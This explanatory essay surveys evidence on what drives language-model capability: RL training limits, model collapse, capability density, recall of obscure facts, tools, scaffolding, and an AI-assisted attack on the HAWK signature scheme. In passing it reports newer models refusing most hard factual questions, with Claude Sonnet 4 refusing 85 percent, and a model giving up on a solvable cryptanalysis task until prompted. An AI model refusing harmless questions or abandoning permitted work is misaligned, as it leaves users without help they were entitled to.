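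These results raise the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. The paper also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained models wrote, and it concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions could add new methods, as one would expect when the training data contains information from outside the base model.

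The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

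A high pass@k shows that a model can produce correct answers, but some of them may be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 23 percent chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would reduce this problem.

The measure is also a poor guide to usefulness when nobody can check the attempts. If training raises a model's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the base model could already solve the problem in a sense, but only the trained model is useful in practice. In the extreme case, a model that gives every token some probability could eventually write any proof, as could a program that lists all strings.

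Even 1,000 failures in a row do not prove that a base model cannot solve a problem. Its true success rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but it may not be zero. The best evidence for a new ability would be a model that reliably solves, with valid reasoning, a whole class of problems on which its base model fails in thousands of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that a suitable sequence of training tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position in between and attributes the improvement to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

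AlphaZero's progress from random play to superhuman strength is a strong reason to doubt that the ceiling applies to all training. The rules of the game provided a perfect check on its results, and even its early versions won some games, so it always had successes to learn from. A language model that never solves a problem has no such successes, but easier tasks can provide them, and the skills it learns on those tasks may help it solve harder ones. The 2025 result is good evidence about the training runs studied, but it doesn't establish what longer or better-designed training can achieve.

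### Training on a model's own output

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can ruin the model if nothing checks that output and no fresh data is added. This process is called model collapse, and Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events disappear from the output and the model's behaviour becomes much narrower.

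Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If it does, a model that learns word frequencies only from this sample will never use the word, so later models trained on its output can't learn it either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides limited samples. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best weights. Such errors build up over the generations.

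The mathematics is simplest for a bell curve. Suppose a curve is fitted to 100 numbers by the standard maximum-likelihood method, and each later generation is fitted to 100 new numbers drawn from the previous curve. On average, each fit reduces the variance by one percent, so about 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for such curves if synthetic data completely replace the real data in every generation. It also argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

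*Context Collapse* cites a theorem that sounds much more pessimistic, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both claims can be true, because a model may stop improving as its dataset grows without getting steadily worse from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if it makes significantly larger errors than if it had been trained on the same amount of natural data.

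Experiments show that synthetic data can help when combined with real data. Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real text and had it generate more text. They then trained a new network of the same size from scratch on both. The new network clearly outperformed the first and matched their estimate for an arbitrarily large single network trained on the real text alone, even though the generated text contained no new information about the world. One explanation is that the new network combines what the first learned with what it learns from its own random start, much like a small ensemble.

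Checking the outputs is another way to prevent collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a program to select synthetic questions that target the current model's weaknesses, and a trusted labeller to answer them. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified examples so far, so errors in one model's weights do not pass directly to the next. The labeller's answers are another source of information.

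Developers can't apply these remedies as easily to text from the web, because they often don't know which passages a model wrote or whether anyone checked them. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing methods assume control over the training process, knowledge of the model that generated the text, or reliable labels. It also cites studies that question how long self-improvement can last, including one in which the gains from later training reversed.

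## What released models show about size, knowledge and skill

Most of the controlled experiments use small networks or artificial facts. Released models are larger and come from many developers, so they show how size and ability relate in practice. Over the past few years, models of a given size have become much better at reasoning, mathematics and programming, but their recall of obscure facts has barely improved.

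### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get from each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

density = (effective parameters) / (actual parameters).

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same test score. Its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

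The reference models had only 5 million to 828 million parameters, and most did no better than guessing on the tests. The researchers therefore worked in two steps. They first fitted a formula for the reference models' loss on worked answers to the test questions:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. They then used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score. To find a model's effective size, they run the calculation backwards from its score, assuming that the reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

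Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open models, starting with Llama-1 from February 2023. They tested the models on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logical reasoning), MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while the later Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. In one comparison, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat Mistral-7B, which had come out four months earlier and was about three times as large.

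Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the November 2025 update covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year. Aaron Scher gives an example from the Qwen family. On an index that combines several benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scores 28 and the older Qwen2.5-72B, with nine times as many parameters, scores 29.

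Some of the apparent progress may come from test contamination, where the training data include test questions or close copies of them. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models because the data used for later training can resemble the benchmarks. But many developers now add similar material to the main training data too, which the researchers acknowledge can inflate the densities. Xiao and colleagues also develop the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest they measured.

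In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) also distrust a scale that depends on tiny reference models built by the same team. They suggest, too, that density may be rising simply because developers spend more computation on small models. Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute much of the increase to more and better data, noting that Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. This second objection matters for how much computation training takes, but much less for whether file size limits ability. If longer training makes a file of the same size more capable, its size had not yet set the limit.

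More parameters may sometimes reduce performance. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that performance on computer security tasks peaks at a medium model size, because larger models tend to correct the irregularities that reveal an attack. Their evidence for the peak is thin, since it comes from twelve models on a single benchmark, and differences in training could explain the peak.

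### A test of obscure facts

Four of the five benchmarks behind the densing law mainly test skills. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* instead tests facts that a model can't work out. Some of its 1,400 questions ask for the year a particular museum or sports club was founded, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Even if a model can narrow a founding year down to the last 500 years, specifying it still takes about 9 bits.

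Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity by giving them to six models of increasing ability. Level 1 contains questions that a model with 0.5 billion parameters could answer, and level 5 contains those that required a model with about a trillion. None of the six could answer the questions in level 7. A model's overall score is its average score across the seven levels, excluding 89 ambiguous or faulty questions.

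Li compared 93 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameter count. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 91 percent of the variation in scores.

The score can rise logarithmically with model size even if the number of facts a model stores grows in direct proportion to its size. Obscure facts vastly outnumber famous ones, so each further level of obscurity covers many more facts. A model might need to store ten times as many facts to score well on one or two more levels.

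The close fit is partly due to the test's design. Li chose the levels according to which models could answer each question, and dropped the roughly 15 percent of questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This favours questions on which larger models do better. But the relationship is similar on SimpleQA, a separately designed test of short factual questions (R² = 0.90), although Li had scores for only ten models.

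Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among 41 such models in the study, the total number of parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, and the number active for each token explained 41 percent. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap is exaggerated because most of these models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. In an earlier version of the study, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 when based on total parameters and 1.69 when based on active ones.

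### Better reasoning, similar recall

To see whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, Li examined 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li made the same calculation for published scores on other benchmarks:

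| Test | Main content | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Recall may have improved even though the result is not statistically significant. By the study's formula, a gain of 0.13 points a month would let a model recall as much as a model about 1.3 times its size from a year earlier. At the top of the confidence interval, that factor would be about 1.8. Both factors are far below the 11 that the densing law implies.

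The two findings are consistent if skills can be compressed but independent facts cannot. Many settings of the weights can carry out a procedure such as solving an equation, and better training can find the ones that use much less of the model's capacity. An independent fact takes the same number of bits however good the training is. Results on MMLU lie in between, as expected for a test that requires both widely known facts and reasoning.

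Arithmetic also shows that recall could not keep up with the densing law for long. If a network stores 2 bits of facts in each 16-bit parameter, the amount it stores could double only three times before the facts filled every bit. At one doubling every 3.5 months, recall would reach that limit in less than a year, while skills have no such obvious limit.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Contamination could produce a similar pattern. Training data may include many questions from popular reasoning benchmarks but few of Li's obscure ones, which would raise only the reasoning scores. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, yet scores at a fixed size have barely changed. This is evidence against contamination, but it is weak because it comes from only ten models.

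Newer models also decline to answer more often, which could hide an improvement in what they know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the level 5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85 percent and scored 21.5 points lower overall, although it may well have known just as much. Li's current scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer. The first version of the study deducted a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, so greater caution would have tended to help newer models on questions they could not answer. The trend was flat under that scoring too. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with several statistical controls and never found a change of more than 0.4 points a month in either direction. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

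Differences in training data are harder to rule out, because recall depends on how often the training text states a fact. The models in Li's study named well-known places and institutions correctly 73 percent of the time but gave the correct founding year only 47 percent, probably because many texts about a bridge or museum never mention its age. They also recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as researchers with distinctive names and similar citation counts.

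Models of similar size can differ greatly in recall. Nemotron-70B scored like a typical model with 490 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model with 18 billion, perhaps because it often refuses to answer.

Developers may also have had little reason to improve recall of obscure facts. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's analysis expects the rarest facts to have too little economic value to justify the training. The flat trend could mean either that models have run out of space or that developers have used the space for other things. The controlled experiments filled networks to capacity, so they are better evidence of a limit.

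### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models. Li estimated them by working backward from how many facts each model gets right. He tested the method on open models by leaving out one at a time and estimating its size from the others. Of these estimates, 72 percent were within a factor of two of the true size and 86 percent were within a factor of three. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

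Even this wide range understates the uncertainty. The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that its code, contrary to the paper's description, raised negative scores to zero, which mostly helped small models. They also judged about 9 percent of the questions to be ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they don't trust either. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. He then revised the scoring and removed faulty questions.

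The largest open model in the study has 1.6 trillion parameters, so estimates above that size extrapolate beyond the data. Refusals also distort the estimates. Claude Opus's estimated size fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, while its refusal rate rose. Li treats such estimates as lower bounds. These problems affect the estimates for individual closed models much more than the comparison over time of open models, whose sizes are public.

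### Efficiency gains in training

The amount of computation used for training depends on both the size of the model and the size of the dataset. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, a common approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data.

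Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that it fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a factor of 16 to 60 per year. A commenter objects that this result depends largely on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much computation for what they could do that later models look efficient by comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, puts the factor at about 6 per year.

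The sixfold estimate is lower than the densing law's elevenfold yearly fall in parameters, as one would expect if developers make up for some of the missing parameters by training on more data.

Some of the gain depends on larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the falling cost of running models comes mostly from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. But when Xiao and colleagues examined several models that developers had made by shrinking or distilling larger ones, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspect that the others needed more training.

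Recent disclosures suggest that many outsiders had overestimated the computation used to train leading models. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Estimates of efficiency that rely on outsiders' guesses about computation may therefore be too low for recent models. McCandlish still considers computation an important foundation for AI research.

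### Better scores without better text prediction

Two Anthropic and OpenAI disclosures separate what a model learns from its main training on text from what it learns afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after its main training and leaves out the later reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores from an index that combines many benchmarks:

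| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

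These figures are also a reason to be cautious about Li's size estimates. On the obscure questions, GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent and o3 scored 76.9 percent. Under Li's formula, this gap would imply a fivefold difference in size. The two models' equal losses make such a large difference doubtful, though they do not prove that the models have the same number of parameters. Training after the text stage and reasoning before answering probably changed how much each model could retrieve.

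Text prediction has recently begun to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's code. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between those models came almost entirely from later stages of training, though he adds that the sample is small. Without the models' sizes and datasets, outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent improvement comes from more parameters, more data or better methods.

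### Size as a legal threshold

McCandlish argues that a legal threshold of 10^26 training operations can miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would probably bring more of its own models under regulation.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses size as a sign of capability. Recital 98 suggests that a model is general enough to count as "general-purpose" if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data by predicting parts of that data. Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether such a model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. They include its number of parameters, the quality or size of its dataset, training computation, benchmark results and the number of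 users. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Evidence from released models suggests that parameter count is a rough guide to how many facts a model can recall unaided, but a poor guide to its skills. Any fixed threshold for skill also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take fewer than 5 × 10^22 after three years. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold and to designate models below it. For skills, direct tests are better grounds for these decisions than the size of the model or its dataset.

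## The same model with and without tools and scaffolding

Released models differ in size, training and the software around them. Running one model under different conditions removes most of these differences because the weights stay the same. In such comparisons, time to reason, tools and better scaffolding can double a model's score or leave it unchanged.

Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimated how much training computation would have to increase to match the improvement from a better prompt, a tool or a scaffold. For most of the methods they reviewed, it would have to increase more than fivefold, and for some more than twentyfold. Some of the methods also adjusted the weights, so not every comparison was of an unchanged model.

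### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

The simplest change is to let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which adds computing time but no outside information.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this change to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning first. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half its attempts.

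The researchers then took the article away and asked four questions, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse. A direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question would ask which band first played at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

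GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning cut the failures to 11 or 12 percent. Across the models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20 percent of the facts that the first test had not found. The models' answers to a given question also became more consistent, so lucky guesses don't explain the recovery.

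The models had no search tool, so the facts they recovered must have come from their weights, apart from any clues in the question. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a model has run out of capacity.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 percent of the stored rare facts and 84.6 percent of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

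Size still limited how many facts the smaller models stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the version with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85 percent of the facts, and the version with 27 billion failed to store 23 percent.

The study probably overstates the gap between storage and recall. It counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four of another set. The article text, about 100 words long, may also have contained clues, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Facts from Wikipedia are also relatively prominent, so a model that has stored nearly all of them may still have no room for the far larger number of obscure facts that Wikipedia leaves out.

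### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of subjects, designed so that a quick internet search won't answer them. Developers often report two scores on it, one for the model alone and one with tools such as web search and a code interpreter. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a comparison by R&D World (2026), and DeepSeek's own results as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

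| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

With tools, DeepSeek's open-weight model almost matches the best of the other models without tools. Tools removed 30 percent of its errors but only about 10 percent of Fable 5.1's. The stronger models may already have learned, or be able to derive, most of what the tools would provide. The developers did not all use the same tools, so small differences between the gains mean little.

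A search tool could also find the exam's answers on a website. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE, had another model check every transcript for answers copied from such sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong.

Tools made a much larger difference on some visual tasks. Chartography tests precise reading of specialised charts. In BenchCAD, a model sees several views of a machine part and writes a program that reproduces its shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by their combined volume, so a perfect copy scores 1. GDP.pdf tests the use of long professional documents. In all three, the tools were an image-cropping program and a closed computing environment with standard software.

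| Test | Fable 5, without / with tools | Opus 5, without / with tools | Fable 5.1, without / with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (%) | 36.6 / 84.2 | 29.6 / 83.0 | 42.6 / 86.2 |
| BenchCAD | 0.376 / 0.675 | 0.366 / 0.821 | 0.437 / 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf (%) | 82.7 / 87.1 | 83.4 / 85.5 | 85.4 / 85.1 |

These tools added almost no information, since the model already had the chart in its context and cropping only enlarges part of it. Fable 5.1 still doubled its Chartography score with them. According to Anthropic, working on an image with code can also be much cheaper than reasoning about it at length.

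The BenchCAD results show that the benefit of a tool depends on the weights. Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored about the same without tools, but Opus 5's gain from tools was one and a half times as large as Fable 5's. On GDP.pdf, tools made no measurable difference to Fable 5.1's score.

Later training can also reduce the need for a tool. The next model, Fable 5.2, scored 73 percent on Chartography without tools and 92 percent with them, according to TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The gain from tools fell from 44 points to 19 within a few months, mostly because the newer model was much better at reading charts without them.

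### Keeping earlier reasoning in the context

A scaffold also determines how much of its earlier work a model can read. This made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

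OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the benchmark to the official scaffold, or "harness". This software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning in the context and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

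GPT-6 Astra, a later model, did far better under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on non-public games. At the "high" reasoning setting, the model scored 54.8 percent with the standard scaffold, for about $40,700, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's methods for keeping its reasoning, for about $18,800. Its best score with the standard scaffold was 62.7 percent, for about $26,100. TheZvi reports that Fable 5.2 improved from 79 to 97.7 percent under a similar change.

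Keeping the reasoning preserved the model's conclusions from earlier moves and saved it from repeating work. Anyone who saw only the lower score could easily have attributed the failure to the model's weights, when it came largely from not keeping the reasoning.

### When the scaffold contains the solution

A scaffold could also raise a score because its author worked out the answers and wrote them into the software. Even a small scaffold could hold many answers. Ten thousand lines of 80 characters take up 6.4 million bits. In a game with eight possible moves, each move takes three bits, so those lines could hold more than 2,000 complete solutions of 1,000 moves each.

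*ARC-AGI-3* describes a milder version of this problem. Researchers built scaffolds for the test before they had access to all the public games. When the foundation ran these scaffolds on the full set, the results were extremely uneven. With the same model, one scaffold scored 97 percent in one game and zero in another. The scaffold evidently suited some games and helped little in others.

A fair comparison uses tasks that the scaffold's author has not seen, fixes the software before the test begins, and gives each version the same model and a similar budget. Researchers can also test a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the score hardly changes, the software probably accounts for most of it.

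OpenAI's two settings pass the most important of these tests because they are general features that the company also uses in ChatGPT, and they contain nothing about the games. The GPT-6 Astra results also come from games that were not public.

In *Continual Harness*, Karten compared two scaffolds that used the same model and the same connection to the games. Neither had access to the rules, the source code or the scoring method. Continual Harness, which revises its own instructions and skills as it plays, scored 20.54 percent for $774, while the other scored 8.25 percent for $5,674. But the games were public, so Karten could have known them while designing the software. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) addresses a related problem by excluding models with special training on the puzzles. It reports that general scaffolds could still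 solve a substantial fraction of ARC-AGI-1 for $0.25 to $0.62 per puzzle.

Sometimes the model writes its own tools. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols.

### One model in several scaffolds

Scaffolds differ in which tools they offer, how they manage context and when they stop. The table shows how much each model's scores varied. The software repair figures come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results. The HAL figures, from a project that evaluates AI agents, appear in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests long office tasks that involve several languages.

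| Model | Tasks | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Software repair | 23.2 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software repair | 33.6 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 Medium | HAL | 12 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL | 34 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | 69.8 | 92.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | PolyWorkBench | 78.1 | 79.0 |

In the HAL results, the largest gaps are between a scaffold built for programming and a general-purpose one. Differences among established programming scaffolds are usually smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that a model's success rate varied by 0 to 8 points across scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026) also reports modest differences in quality and large ones in running time, for investment banking tasks.

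Giving a model fewer tools can improve its performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a case in which reducing the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised a model's success rate from 80 to 100 percent.

A scaffold can also divide the work among several copies of a model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team, according to R&D World. In another test, where agents had to rebuild programs without seeing their source code, Anthropic found that a team of five reached 60 percent in half the time a single agent needed, but used more tokens. TheZvi reports that 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 translated the entire proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours.

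### Limits of extra help

No scaffold in the survey of software repair made up for an older model's weaknesses. The best one brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 53.6 percent, while Claude Opus 4 reached 73.2 percent with a scaffold that had brought the older model to 49.0 percent. Differences between scaffolds also appear to shrink as models improve, but the survey's range for the newest models combines results from Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so it isn't a clean comparison.

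It is unclear whether weaker models depend more on their scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an evaluation that found they do. In *PolyWorkBench*, however, performance varied most across scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models, and GLM-5.1 did almost equally well in every scaffold.

A model has to learn how to use a scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* describes a method for training a model inside existing scaffolds. The training raised the model's score by only 0.6 points in the software made for that model, but by 22.6 points in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Before the training, the model probably couldn't make good use of Codex, and fixing that required changing its weights.

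A model also needs a reliable way to detect its mistakes. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that repairs tend to succeed when the scaffold returns a useful signal, such as a specific error message. When a model checks its work against its own standards, it often misses errors.

More reasoning can eventually make results worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a test of Opus 5 on programming tasks at five levels of effort. The score rose from 76.7 percent at the lowest level to 89.8 percent at the third, then fell slightly to 88.3 and 88.4 percent at the fourth and fifth. The testers found that the model wrote more complicated programs with more errors at the highest levels. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a typical failed attempt used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as a successful one with the same model and scaffold. The extra tokens may not have caused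 the failures, since hard tasks take longer, but the result shows that persistence alone often isn't enough.

OpenAI notes that a model can perform slightly worse when its context is nearly full, which is one reason to summarise old material. But a summary may leave out something that later proves important.

### The attack on HAWK

Benchmark tasks have known answers, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case in which nobody knew the answer in advance. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let people use a secret key to prove that a message came from them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

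HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but not whether anyone could find one. The model found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected running time at three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security.

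The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes the human guidance as project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. By this account, the central mathematical idea did not come from the researcher.

The tools let the model read published papers on cryptography and calculate reliably with Python and Sage, a program for advanced mathematics. The model could therefore look up the earlier result on symmetries, though its weights may also have contained it.

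The computation took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the company's usage prices. The scaffold ran several copies of the model, which could exchange messages. Two of them investigated the decisive idea. The first dismissed it as unworkable, but the second found a way to make it work, and eventually both agreed that the attack was effective. A single agent might well have abandoned the idea.

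The weights supplied the skill to understand the papers, develop the idea and test it. Human experts had the same literature and software for two years without finding the attack. Weaker models would probably have failed too, since Anthropic says that language models a year earlier could not break even the most basic ciphers.

HAWK's public specification determines the symmetries of its lattice. As with Neptune's position, the information was already available, and the hard part was working out the result.

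Anthropic reports no runs without the papers, the second agent or the researcher, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. A companion project gives some idea of how much the human contributed. In that project, the same model made an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still far from practical. In the first runs, the model had declared the task impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, and the model then rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas.

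The researcher's published messages in that project total about 90 words. In them, the researcher set the target and insisted on original research but offered no cryptographic ideas. The model wrote about a billion tokens in response and found the attack in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.
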